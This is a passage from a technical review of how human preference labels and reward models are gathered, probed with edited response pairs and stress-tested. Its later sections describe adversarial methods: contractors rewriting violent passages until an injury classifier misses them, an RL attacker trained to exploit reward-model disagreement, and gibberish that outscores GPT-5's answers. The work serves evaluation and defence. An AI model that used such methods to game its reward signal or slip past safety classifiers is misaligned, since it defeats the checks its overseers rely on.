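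The formula depends only on the ratio of a to b, so it can overestimate how easily people distinguish items that are very close together. Under the formula, a user whose ideal is at 0.001 can choose between items at −0.001 and 0.001 as easily as a user whose ideal is at 1 can choose between items at −1 and 1, but nobody may be able to tell the first pair apart. Info-Synth moves its items closer together as its estimate improves, so its later queries could resemble a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. Bıyık and colleagues' minimum noticeable difference would help prevent this.

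Nadagouda and colleagues tested the method in three settings:

| Test | Source of the answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial items and users | Simulated | More accurate than random queries, and than an earlier search method when answers were noisy |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Recorded choices by three people, analysed separately | About as accurate as scoring every available pair, in much less time |
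| Tuning a simulated wheeled robot | A program that compared tracking errors | Best results in every experiment |

No person answered a query that Info-Synth had invented, because the Reddit test could use only pairs that people had already labelled. In the robot test, a program answered the queries, and it did not simulate the proposed difficulty of comparing dissimilar items. It answered almost at random when two runs were similar and with near certainty when one was much better. The idea that very different items confuse people is a plausible assumption, but these experiments did not measure it.

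### Letting people call a tie

Preference datasets rarely let raters say they are indifferent. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) attributes this to the impression that ties provide no useful information. Raters who see no difference must choose an option anyway, and their choices look like disagreement.

In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) had six people compare 120 pairs of chatbot answers, with the option to call a tie. They excluded one person who agreed less with the others. In 63% of the cases where two of the remaining five disagreed, one called a tie and the other picked an answer. When both picked an answer, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68.

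Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether a difference was big enough to matter. This is easier to handle than opposite preferences, because raters could share a single set of scores and differ only in their thresholds for a tie. However, the sample was small, and some people may call a tie to avoid a difficult decision, as respondents to the British survey about imaginary laws seem to have done by choosing its middle option.

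Labels should therefore distinguish equal quality from inability to judge. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) offers annotators "Tie" for equally good responses and a separate option for cases where both are bad or the annotator cannot judge. This is better than a forced choice, but when the responses are proofs, for example, the second option still groups raters who know that both are wrong with raters who can't follow either. Only the first group has useful information about the proofs.

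### Asking how sure people are

A rater's stated confidence gives a learner more detail than a tie. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), Zhang, Dao and colleagues had 13 people compare 40 pairs of vibrations from a game controller and rate their confidence in each choice from 1 to 5. The learner chose pairs by information gain and gave less weight to unsure answers. If one vibration scores a point higher than another, the predicted chance that a person picks it is about 54% at confidence 1 and about 94% at confidence 4.

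The finished model correctly predicted 92.3% of choices in a final test, although many test pairs compared the vibration it scored highest with one it scored much lower. Zhang and colleagues did not test a version without confidence ratings, so the study can't show how much the ratings helped. They also converted confidence to noise in the same way for everyone, and acknowledge that people may use the confidence scale differently.

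The model treats an answer with confidence 5 as almost free of error. That is reasonable for vibrations, where people are judging their own sensations, but risky for factual questions. Weighting by confidence would give extra influence to mistakes like those in Recchia and colleagues' study, where checking online made people more confident in wrong answers. Developers could reduce the risk by using questions with known answers to measure how often raters are right at each confidence level.

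### Raters who need to see more examples

Sometimes a rater can't answer a question until they have seen similar cases. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone sorting web pages into basketball and everything else. They hesitate over a page selling basketball shirts, but after seeing a few more such pages, they decide how to treat all basketball clothing and no longer hesitate. Researchers had observed people doing this in earlier experiments.

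In the model, each new query from an unfamiliar group has a probability β of triggering the decision, and the person says "I don't know" until then. With β = 0.1, the learner waits about ten queries on average. Huang and colleagues prove that learning remains possible but requires extra queries, whose number grows roughly in proportion to 1/β and to the number of unfamiliar groups. The learner can avoid much of the wait if these groups are rare or if its remaining hypotheses already agree about them.

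This complicates a policy of dropping every question that people decline to answer. A learner that stops asking about basketball clothing after one "I don't know" may never get the answer the person would have given after seeing a few more examples. But the person is deciding where to draw a boundary, and the examples they happen to see may influence that decision. A developer could check for this by showing different people the examples in different orders.

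### Asking what drove the choice

A learner can also get more from each question by asking for a reason. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) showed people two ways for a car to drive and asked which they preferred and which feature, such as speed or distance from other cars, mattered most. Ten people answered 20 queries with this extra question and 20 without. They later chose the driving style learned with the extra question 74% of the time.

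In a pilot study, people also made more accurate comparisons when they had to name a feature. Naming a feature may have helped them think, but Basu and colleagues point out that their algorithm chose pairs differing in only a few features, which were probably easier to compare. The method requires features that people can understand. People's answers about features may also be unreliable, since many participants in Wu's experiment with swapped chatbot responses gave reasons for choices they had not made.

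Basu and colleagues let people skip the feature question when they were unsure. In simulations for one set of preferences, this raised the probability the learner assigned to nearly correct values from 0.6 to 0.8. They then gave the selection algorithm information about when people were likely to skip. They expected a further improvement, but the probability fell to 0.23. They suspected that this information interacted badly with volume removal, the method they used to choose queries. Bıyık and colleagues later proved that volume removal is flawed, which makes this explanation more plausible, but nobody reran the experiment with information gain to check.

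### Predicting where people will agree

All these methods need a person to look at the question first. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, tested whether AI ratings can predict which questions people will agree on. About nine people rated each response to 100 prompts, as text or as speech, and three AI models rated the same responses.

When an AI model gave two responses very different scores, people tended to agree more about which was better. For GPT-4o, the main AI rater, the rank correlation between score gap and human agreement was 0.38 for text and 0.23 for speech, and the other two models showed the same pattern. One person picked the same winner as the full panel 76–78% of the time on the prompts with the widest score gaps, but only 49–52% of the time, which is about chance, on those with the narrowest.

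Broukhim and colleagues propose using two raters for text when the AI gap exceeds 23 points out of 100, and three otherwise. This would save a third of the cost on prompts with wide gaps. It also keeps ambiguous prompts in the data and gives them a third rater, which is safer than removing them.

The correlations are modest, and other measures of a model's uncertainty may not predict agreement at all. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) compared 11 measures of difficulty across 29 models and found that model-based estimates used to choose training examples do not always match disagreement among people. So if a learner asks questions where its own predictions are uncertain, people won't necessarily find those questions hard, or the others easy.

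People can also agree and be wrong. Participants in Broukhim and colleagues' study rated longer responses higher. If AI raters share that preference, they will confidently predict agreement on pairs where the only real difference is length. Screening would then favour questions on which people and AI make the same mistake.

### Choosing questions for language models

Recent work has applied query selection to language models, but mostly without putting the chosen questions to new raters. For example, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tests its method on existing preference datasets and synthetic data. Recorded labels come from real people, but the learner can choose only from pairs that someone has already judged. Researchers also can't tell from these labels whether a series of carefully chosen questions would tire or confuse people more than a random mix.

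Choosing queries may help less when people answer them. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) studied simulated control tasks, mostly with perfect labels from a program. With crowd workers' labels, none of the methods did better by choosing its queries than by asking random ones, and all of them predicted the labels poorly. The methods assumed a single annotator, so differences between workers may have caused part of the problem.

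Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, instead favour pairs with large predicted differences in quality. Language models trained on their datasets did as well as or better than models trained on standard datasets, with as little as a sixth of the labels. Such pairs should be easy to judge, but a label adds little information if the learner can already predict it. A pair with an obvious winner can still be a good example for a policy to imitate, even if it reveals little about where the reward model is wrong.

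### What easy questions leave out

Dropping hard questions makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it doesn't stop the policy from producing outputs that are hard to judge. Suppose a reward model is right on 90% of easy pairs and 50% of hard ones, and 30% of all pairs are hard. Its accuracy is 90% on a test with only easy pairs, but 78% across all pairs. If training then improves the policy until 60% of pairs are hard, accuracy across all pairs falls to 66%, while the test result stays at 90%.

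Several projects leave out hard cases. The restriction to "much better" choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* makes sense for measuring whether a model can learn clear preferences, but the resulting accuracy is a poor guide to other comparisons. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) first estimates each rater's reliability together with the true preferences, accounting for how hard the pairs are. It then removes pairs that it predicts are ties, because its training method needs a winner. It has no outside answers to compare its estimates against, so it can still mistake an error that most raters share for the true preference.

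Selecting for agreement also removes real differences between people from the data. Raters who want brisk answers will disagree with those who want chatty ones, so the pairs that divide them may be dropped. The reward model will then learn how to score tone from other features that vary with it, such as length.

A learner that tracks its uncertainty at least remains uncertain about questions it never asked. Most reward models output a single score with no estimate of uncertainty, so dropping questions risks arbitrary high scores, just as ignoring declined queries does.

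Developers can limit the damage by sending a random sample of the declined questions to people with more time, better evidence or more expertise. If raters decline 3,000 of 10,000 pairs, experts could check 150 of those 3,000 and estimate the reward model's accuracy on the declined pairs to within about eight percentage points. The sample has to be random because experts who choose which questions to answer will probably leave out the hardest ones again. Questions that even the experts can't answer need a separate count because no accuracy estimate covers them.

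## Probing a reward model with edited responses

Raters' time is scarce, but a reward model can score thousands of responses in minutes, so engineers can find out what it has learned by experimenting on it. They edit one attribute of a response, such as its length, its tone or one factual claim, and measure how the score changes. The original and edited versions form an *edited pair*.

Edited pairs can show what a reward model responds to without anyone having to judge the responses. If a friendlier opening raises the score of the advice about dense bread, the reward model rewards friendly openings. Engineers could even reword a proof they can't follow to learn how much its score depends on confident phrasing.

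The scores don't show whether an edit should have changed them. Someone has to compare the two versions, and the comparison is only useful if that person can see what changed and has a view about it. Factual claims are a partial exception. If an editor reverses a correct description of the finger test for dough, the original should score higher whatever raters think.

### Rewriting a response twice

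Engineers can estimate the effect of friendliness without editing any responses, by sorting existing ones into friendly and unfriendly and comparing the average scores. This is the easiest method, but *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) explains why it misleads. If the unfriendly responses also contain more typos, the comparison mixes the effect of typos with the effect of tone, and it can show a large effect even when the reward model ignores tone.

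Rewriting a response keeps its topic and most of its content fixed. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to rewrite responses by changing one attribute and nothing else, but it made other changes too. For example, it nearly always corrected typos, whichever attribute it was supposed to change. The effect of these accidental *off-target changes* on the score gets mixed up with the effect of the attribute under study.

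RATE corrects for unintended edits by rewriting a response twice and comparing the two rewrites. Suppose a brisk answer about bread scores 2.0. A language model makes it friendlier, also fixing two typos, and the new version scores 3.0. The language model then makes the friendly version brisk again, and this third version scores 2.6. Comparing the first two versions gives friendliness a naive effect of 1.0. But the third version is as brisk as the first and still scores 0.6 more, because the typos are gone. RATE compares the second version with the third, neither of which has typos, and gets a corrected effect of 0.4.

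RATE averages these differences over a dataset because a single response is weak evidence. If a response already has the attribute, the first rewrite removes it and the second restores it. RATE also reports the effects of adding and removing the attribute separately, because making an unhelpful answer helpful can change the score by a different amount than making a helpful one unhelpful. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

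The table shows three responses from the paper. Each effect is the score with the attribute minus the score without it. The first row comes from a different reward model, so its scores are on another scale.

| Response | Attribute | Original | Rewrite | Rewritten back | Effect from one rewrite | Corrected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review full of typos | Starts with a vowel | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
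| Scruffy list of the advantages of solid-state drives | Longer | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| List of what a criminal justice degree is able to do | Positive tone | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The film review comes from a test with a known answer. Reber and colleagues assumed that a review's first letter shouldn't affect a sensible reward model's score, and they added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. As they added more typos, the simple comparison and the single rewrite both made an opening vowel look more harmful, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

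On widely used reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of how people measured it. They also examined a reward model whose developers had tried to reduce an earlier model's length bias. RATE showed a smaller improvement than the simple comparison did, and the newer model may have started to penalise complexity.

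### Where the correction fails

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average if off-target changes are equally likely in both directions of rewriting and their effect on the score simply adds to the attribute's effect.

The first assumption fails when the second rewrite undoes an unintended change made by the first. Suppose the friendlier bread answer also gained a useful tip worth 0.3, and the language model cut the tip when it made the answer brisk again. The corrected effect would still be 0.4, but only 0.1 of it would come from friendliness. This problem is especially likely when testing the effect of length, since a longer answer usually has room for more facts and a shorter one has to lose some.

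The criminal justice degree in the table is a real case. GPT-4o changed "able to" to "unable to" to make the tone negative, and the second rewrite restored the original meaning, so RATE's correction left the effect unchanged at 0.07, the largest among the ten sentiment examples in that part of the paper. Much of that effect presumably comes from the list no longer making sense rather than from the gloomier tone.

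Reber and colleagues recommend comparing the scores of the original responses with those of the twice-rewritten versions, because a gap reveals off-target changes. The degree example would pass this check, since its score returned almost exactly to its original value.

The second assumption fails if, for example, a friendly opening raises the reward more in a tidy answer than in a messy one. RATE then measures the effect in tidy, machine-written text. This may be the more useful measurement for a chatbot, since all its answers are machine-written, but it is less informative about how the reward model scores responses written by people.

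### Edits that reverse a choice

RATE measures an average effect, but Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, try to explain individual choices. They take two responses that a reward model has scored and have GPT-4o rewrite the higher-scoring one to be worse, or the lower-scoring one to be better, in one of 15 respects such as clarity, politeness or correctness. They count the attribute as strongly relevant to the reward model's choice if the edit reverses that choice, and as weakly relevant if it doesn't.

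In one example, a user asked about the owner of a phone number. Two reward models with the same architecture but different training data both preferred the response that refused to give out private information, so an ordinary test would have marked both as correct. Editing the refusal showed that their preferences depended on different qualities. One model stopped preferring the refusal when it became less polite or less assertive, while the other stopped only when edits made it less informative or made it reveal sensitive information.

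A weakness of the method is that it instructed GPT-4o to make the edited response better or worse overall than the response it was compared with, as well as in the chosen respect. A "less assertive" refusal was therefore also supposed to be a worse one, so we can't tell which change caused a reversal in the reward model's preference.

A follow-up test used a much narrower edit, inserting "the hell" into polite questions such as "What do you mean?", as GPT-4o had often done to make them ruder. Across 110 such pairs, the three smaller reward models gave the rude version the higher score 51% to 75% of the time, and two larger ones did so 30% and 15% of the time. Jiang and colleagues treat every such case as a fault, without having asked raters. They are probably right about most cases, but these were replies to harmful or sensitive questions, and some raters might not mind a rude answer to somebody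 who wants to bet on dog fights.

### Testing an explanation in both directions

A list of 15 attributes can miss those its designers did not think of. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to propose its own plain-language explanations for the scores of two responses, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context". To test each explanation, another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the first edit should raise the score and the second should lower it. Explanations that pass both tests become training examples of good explanations.

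Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainer's proposals passed both tests. The rate was 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training, and 19% to 23% for attributes from Jiang and colleagues' fixed list. A score change of any size in the right direction counts as a pass, so edits that moved scores at random would pass both tests about a quarter of the time. The fixed attributes fell below that rate, probably because many of them did not fit the pair they were applied to.

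He and colleagues compare each edited response with the original and don't apply RATE's correction. The two-way test still gives some protection against accidental changes. If the editor tidies every response it edits, scores rise in both tests, which makes the first easier to pass and the second harder. The two-way test doesn't help when the accidental change reverses along with the intended one.

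One chatbot, when asked why cattle can fly, gave a confused answer that cattle "have wings or the ability to fly" but are not naturally capable of flight. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised the answer's score from 0.3 to 3.0. The edit made the answer more direct, as intended, but it also added a clear and correct statement to a confused answer. In the opposite test, the editor moved a correct conclusion to the end of a better answer, and the score fell from 7.1 to 5.8. That answer stayed correct, so the drop of 1.3 is probably a better measure of how much directness affects the score.

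An explanation that passes both tests may describe a good habit. He and colleagues found that one reward model favoured direct answers and step-by-step instructions, which most people would want. To pick out biases, they kept an explanation as a candidate only if it passed both tests and came from a pair where people had preferred the other response. A language model then merged and filtered the candidates. From 50 pairs, they identified six biases in that reward model, including a preference for padding, prestigious-sounding language and repetition of the user's own details. Training reward models on edited pairs aimed at such biases raised their scores on a test of reward hacking by 1 to 8 points, compared with 0.6 to 6 points for the same amount of ordinary data.

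The condition based on human preferences is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because raters judged the original pair, not the edited one. Suppose raters preferred response B because A contained an error, while the reward model preferred A because it used numbered steps. Numbered steps would meet both conditions and become a candidate bias, even if every rater likes them. Some human labels will also be mistakes, and each mistake can turn a good habit into a suspected bias.

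### Asking people about the edited pair itself

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used RATE's double rewriting to make pairs of responses that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per attribute and could call a tie. The researchers compared the majority choice with the scores of four reward models.

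The reward models chose the version with more structure, such as lists, in 89.5% of pairs, and raters chose it about as often. The reward models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, but raters chose it in only 21%. Without the raters' choices for comparison, the reward models would have wrongly appeared biased toward structure and indifferent to jargon.

Reward models and people can also have similar average preferences but disagree on individual pairs. The reward models chose flattering versions only slightly less often than people did, yet they disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of pairs. Across all five attributes, the average disagreement rate was 39.4%.

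A reward model's disagreement with human raters is more informative when the raters agree with one another. The published agreement scores imply that, excluding ties, all three raters made the same choice on about 42% of the structure pairs, 32% of the jargon pairs, 22% of the flattery pairs and 16% of the length pairs. Three people choosing at random would be unanimous 25% of the time. Raters preferred the shorter version in about two-thirds of the length pairs, so the overall preference is probably real. But on any single length pair, disagreeing with a two-to-one majority is only weak evidence that the reward model is wrong.

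Judges agreed most on vagueness, where they were unanimous on 57% of pairs. The vagueness pairs concerned language-processing research and needed expert judges, so three of the paper's authors judged them. These judges therefore knew what the study was testing for.

Editing may itself change what people prefer. In ordinary training data, when only one of two responses contained jargon, people chose that response 54% of the time, far more often than in the edited pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that an attribute stands out more when it is nearly the only difference. Another likely reason is that jargon in ordinary responses often comes with better content. The edited pairs are therefore better evidence of whether jargon is good in itself, but developers can't rely on either figure to predict how users will react to a single answer shown alone.

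### Whether the edit changed only one thing

Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters said which version they liked, but their answers don't show whether they were reacting to the intended change. The paper illustrates a length edit with a sentence about the benefits of exercise. The longer version adds that people should jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day, and mentions cortisol. A rater could prefer it for the advice or reject it for the technical language, and either choice would count as an opinion about length.

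The earliest large checks of edited text tested programs that swap words for near-synonyms until a classifier's output changes. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced one such program and found that people gave the original and edited versions of film reviews the same label, positive or negative, 92% of the time. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) retested that program and another in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asking people the stricter question of whether the changes preserved the meaning. The average ratings were 3.28 and 2.70, on a scale where 4 meant "agree".

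Both results can be true. "Great character interaction" became "Gargantuan character interaction", which is still praise of a sort, but not something a reviewer would write. Morris and colleagues also warn against asking whether two texts are "similar", as many earlier studies did, because people may say yes when only one word differs, even if that word reverses the meaning.

A larger study found that edits preserved even the labels less reliably. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people original reviews and reviews edited by nine word-swapping programs. People identified the intended sentiment of 89% of the originals but only 72% of the edited versions. For two of the programs the figure was 55%, barely better than guessing. They also identified 60% of the edited texts as computer-altered. A reward model that scored such pairs differently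 might therefore be responding to the same changes that readers noticed.

Newer language models write much more fluently, but fluent edits can still change too much. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) used a language model to rewrite texts to remove references to Islam. Three of the researchers rated the rewrites and found that 96% were fluent and 71% had lost the reference. Only 14% passed every check and got the top mark for keeping the meaning, although 39% passed with a slightly lower mark.

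People also differ over what an edit has done, and how much they differ depends on how definite the question is:

| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Beware of deception* (2023) | Whether a program had corrected the right part of a misleading claim | Kappa of 0.66 |
| *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) | Whether edits to a paper affected its soundness, were plausible and were minimal | Disagreement on 40% of edited conclusions and 33% of edited findings |
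| *Counterfactual Editing for Search Result Explanation* (2023) | Whether edited search queries were natural, clear and close to the original | Kappa of 0.08 to 0.22 |

Some of the disagreement over research papers came from edits that inserted the word "significant" into a finding. Annotators couldn't agree on whether this made the finding a statistical claim.

Automatic checks avoid the disagreement by narrowing the question. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) counts how many edits change the sentiment towards one aspect of a product or service without changing it for any other. This requires a list of aspects in advance, which is hard to write for an open-ended chatbot answer. The AI judges used by He and colleagues gave the edits average marks above 9 out of 10. One of the judges was the model that had written the edits, though a second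 judge gave similar marks.

Reber and colleagues checked their edits by reading them, and Jiang and colleagues report no human check. Independent raters could check edits fairly well. Software can highlight every word that differs between two versions, so a rater who couldn't tell which of two proofs is valid could still notice that an edit meant to change the tone had also changed an equation. The check would work best if raters didn't know which attribute the editor had in mind and were asked to list every difference that might matter. A few hundred pairs would be enough to estimate how often the edits go wrong.

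### Attributes that cannot vary alone

Better editing doesn't help when an attribute is made up of other attributes. An editor can't make a false answer true without changing its content, because the content is what makes it false. Asking how much correctness is worth in a single response, with everything else equal, therefore has no clear meaning, and neither a reward model nor a rater can answer it.

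An editor can replace one claim in a response about bread with another, such as "wait longer" with "bake it now". The reward model's score may then change because one claim is correct, or because one is more common in writing about bread. Averaging over many claims doesn't separate these explanations if true claims are generally more common than false ones.

Changing the question can help separate a reward model's preference for correct answers from a general preference for certain sentences. Suppose one user reports that a dent in their bread dough springs straight back, and another reports that it fills in slowly. "Wait longer" is the right answer for the first user, and "bake it now" is right for the second. If the reward model scores both answers to both questions, each answer is correct once and incorrect once, so any general preference for one of them cancels out. This method works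 only for claims whose truth depends on the situation, so it can't test fixed facts such as the boiling point of water at sea level.

Helpfulness raises a similar difficulty. Reber and colleagues note that asking for a "more helpful" response produces different edits from asking for one that is "more helpful, providing additional relevant information", so the two instructions measure different attributes. They consider some ambiguity of this kind unavoidable. A measured "effect of helpfulness" is therefore the effect of a particular instruction to a particular language model, and two studies that use the same word may have measured different things.

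Even expressions of doubt make claims. To illustrate one of their six biases, He and colleagues use an answer predicting that a system will reach about 70% accuracy. The edited version adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" that the result will be close to that figure. They describe the addition as a way of sounding credible, but it is also a claim, and nothing in the user's question supports those numbers. Whether the reward model is wrong to score the edited version higher depends on whether the confidence is justified, so a rater would have to check the claim before judging the style.

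Other attributes don't apply to the text at all. GPT-4o had to change the sentiment of a neutral question about whether someone wanted their clothes folded to the same size or perfectly square. After two rewrites, the question was whether the clothes were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". A reward model will return a score for that sentence, and a rater will choose between it and the original, but neither the score nor the choice measures how people feel about negative answers. To avoid such cases, Reber and colleagues looked through samples and used only datasets where the attribute consistently made sense.

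## Testing reward models with adversarial responses

Edited pairs test a reward model only on attributes that someone thought to vary. An adversarial test searches for any response that the reward model scores highly but people would reject. ReQueST did an early version of this search by producing clips of simulated behaviour that its reward model scored highly.

A program can check the reward model's score as often as needed, but identifying a failure also requires a judgment about whether people would reject the response. For that judgment, some projects have asked people, while others have relied on a second reward model, AI judges or the researchers' own reading.

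### Contractors who wrote the attacks

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had people both write and judge attacks on a classifier. The classifier read three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and predicted whether people would say the fourth introduced an injury. Like a reward model, it learned from human labels, and its scores determined which sentences a story-writing model could output. The researchers chose injuries because people without special training can easily recognise them.

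Contractors rewrote violent passages until the classifier put the probability of an injury below 5%, even though the text still contained one. An editing tool highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements, sorted by how much each would lower it. The researchers then trained the classifier on these rewrites, on attacks written without the tool and on machine paraphrases. Training doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure with the tool, from 13 minutes to 26. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44.

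The training made no visible difference on ordinary stories. Every version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries in a test of about 100,000 passages, so the test could not show which version was hardest to fool.

People also found the adversarial passages harder to judge. Two labellers disagreed on 0.39% of the ordinary passages and 10.2% of the adversarial ones. Part of the difference arises because almost 98% of the ordinary passages contained no injury, and most of those were presumably easy to judge. But the search also tends to find unclear cases. In an attack on the fully trained classifier, a character who has jumped to her death sees her father smiling at her in the afterlife, which implies that he has died too. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether that sentence introduces an injury. Baum and Lang's halving procedure tended to produce unclear cases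 in the same way.

The contractors' examples became milder as the classifier improved, but when the researchers used the same tool with different tactics, they still found passages with direct injuries that the classifier let through. The contractors' attacks alone would have made the classifier look safer than it was.

Ziegler and colleagues let labellers answer "unsure" when labelling the training data, and trained the classifier to treat those passages as injuries. This is one way to handle declined queries, and it did little harm here because the filter could reject a quarter of harmless passages without making the stories noticeably worse. A reward model that gave every doubtful answer a low score would probably do more harm, since some unusual answers are good.

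### Searching where two reward models disagree

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-RM, a method that automates the search for adversarial responses. Adv-RM uses reinforcement learning to train a language model, the attacker, to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. The second model's low score substitutes for human rejection during the search.

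Let R₁ be the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ the score from the other one, both rescaled so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If R₁ is above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt, the attacker's reward is

R₁ − λR₂

Otherwise, the attacker receives a large penalty. The number λ sets how much a low second score matters, and the researchers tried values from 8 to 12.

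To see why λ has to be large, suppose the bread chatbot can repeat the user's question four times, with scores of R₁ = 1 and R₂ = −3, or give an excellent answer, with R₁ = 6 and R₂ = 1. With λ = 1, the repeated question earns the attacker 4 and the excellent answer earns 5, so the attacker would learn to write excellent answers because the two reward models disagree about how good they are. With λ = 8, the repeated question earns 25 and the excellent answer earns −2.

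Four people then compared the attacker's responses with ordinary ones. They judged 50 samples for each attack method, without knowing which method had produced them, and could call the two responses similar in quality. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the attacker's response and the judge preferred the ordinary one. Two AI judges made the same comparison on a larger set.

| Reward model attacked | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B | Example of a response it scored highly |
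|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeats the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | Has gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | Has no punctuation |

With samples this small, the 83% and 79% could each be off by about ten percentage points. They are still far above the 13% to 24% that people recorded for two simpler attacks, swapping words for synonyms and training a policy against the reward model for too long.

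For Llama-Nemotron, people confirmed 83% of the attacks, but Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. The AI judges had a stricter test, since they had to make the same choice with the responses in either order, but DeepSeek-R1 still confirmed 71%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial responses may fool AI judges as well as reward models, so the human check was useful even for faults that any reader could see.

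### Labels that nobody gave

Adv-RM also uses the attacker's responses to repair the reward model. It pairs each one with an ordinary response, labels the ordinary one as better without consulting human raters, and adds about 1,000 such pairs to the human comparisons. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. With real preference data, policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional one, according to AI judges and another reward model. In a simulated test, the best quality they reached was only slightly higher, so the main gain was stability. The procedure took about three times as much computing as standard training.

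The labelling rule assumes that a response is probably bad if it is unlike ordinary ones and the two reward models disagree strongly about it. Bukharin and colleagues tested this in a simulation that treated a large reward model's scores as the true quality. Disagreement had almost no correlation with the quality of ordinary responses (−0.05), but a strong negative one with the quality of the attacker's responses (−0.70). Disagreement is therefore a useful warning sign only when it is extreme.

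In the human check, the rule would have given the right label every time for the Skywork model. For the other two models, 17% and 21% of the labels would have been wrong, or arbitrary because people saw no difference. Those percentages don't apply directly to the training pairs, which came from attacks on smaller reward models and were not checked by humans.

The rule is safe for a response that only repeats the question, but it could lower the score of a good but unusual response. Suppose the bread chatbot replies only, "Did the dough double in size before you baked it?" A baker might consider this the best reply, because the right advice depends on the answer. But if every response in the labelled data gives advice, one reward model might score the reply very low while the other happens to score it well. Adv-RM would then record the reply as a failure and train the reward model to score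 it lower, even though the only evidence against the reply is the low score, which could be wrong.

Ziegler and colleagues tried training a language model to write passages on which two classifiers disagreed, hoping to find injuries that one of them had missed. Often the passage was harmless and the other classifier had wrongly flagged it. They abandoned the approach early, without collecting careful figures, but the same difficulty arises whenever two models disagree, because at least one must be wrong and the disagreement doesn't show which.

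A person could judge the question about the dough in seconds. Checking a random 100 of the 1,000 pairs would take an hour or two and would estimate the share of wrong labels to within about eight points if the true share is near 20%.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) labels responses as good or bad based on how they were generated. Its method, REFORM, looks for good responses that score too low and bad ones that score too high. To find the good ones, it uses a language model trained to write responses people prefer. At each step, it takes the five most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and favours the one that gives the lowest reward. The response should still be good because a well-trained model wrote it, so a low score should be the reward model's mistake. To find the bad ones, REFORM uses a language model trained on reversed preferences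 and favours the tokens that give the highest reward.

Choosing from ten or more tokens instead of five exposed more bad responses with high scores, but made the text less readable. ReQueST's realism setting had a similar trade-off.

REFORM's labels are only as reliable as its assumption about the writer. Pathmanathan and Huang checked this assumption by having Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, rather than people, rate how harmful the responses were. But a harmless response isn't always a good one. In one of their examples, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. A response labelled worse in the original data suggests dirt or cat litter, and adds that crushed vitamins might cause an allergic reaction. REFORM's supposedly good response is a rambling, misspelled refusal. The reward model gave the refusal −3.6 and the cat-litter answer 0.7, which REFORM counts as an error by the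 reward model. Some people would agree that it is an error, but others would prefer the cat-litter answer.

Retraining on such responses made the reward models less sensitive, on average, to padding, misspellings and repeated phrases, but not to odd capitalisation. Their accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by 0.6 points on one dataset and 1.7 on another. With only 512 test pairs in each, these drops could easily be due to chance. Pathmanathan and Huang avoided human labelling because of its cost, but suggest that developers could collect human preferences on the responses REFORM finds. Doing so for the shampoo example would show whether people prefer the garbled refusal.

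### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Confirming the most extreme failures so far takes almost no human judgment. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of how well reward models pick the better response. They searched for meaningless text that the model would score highly, then compared those scores with the ones it gave GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts.

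| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – |
| Gibberish from the first search | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish from the second search | 43.8 | 100% |
| Random text | −3.4 | 0% |

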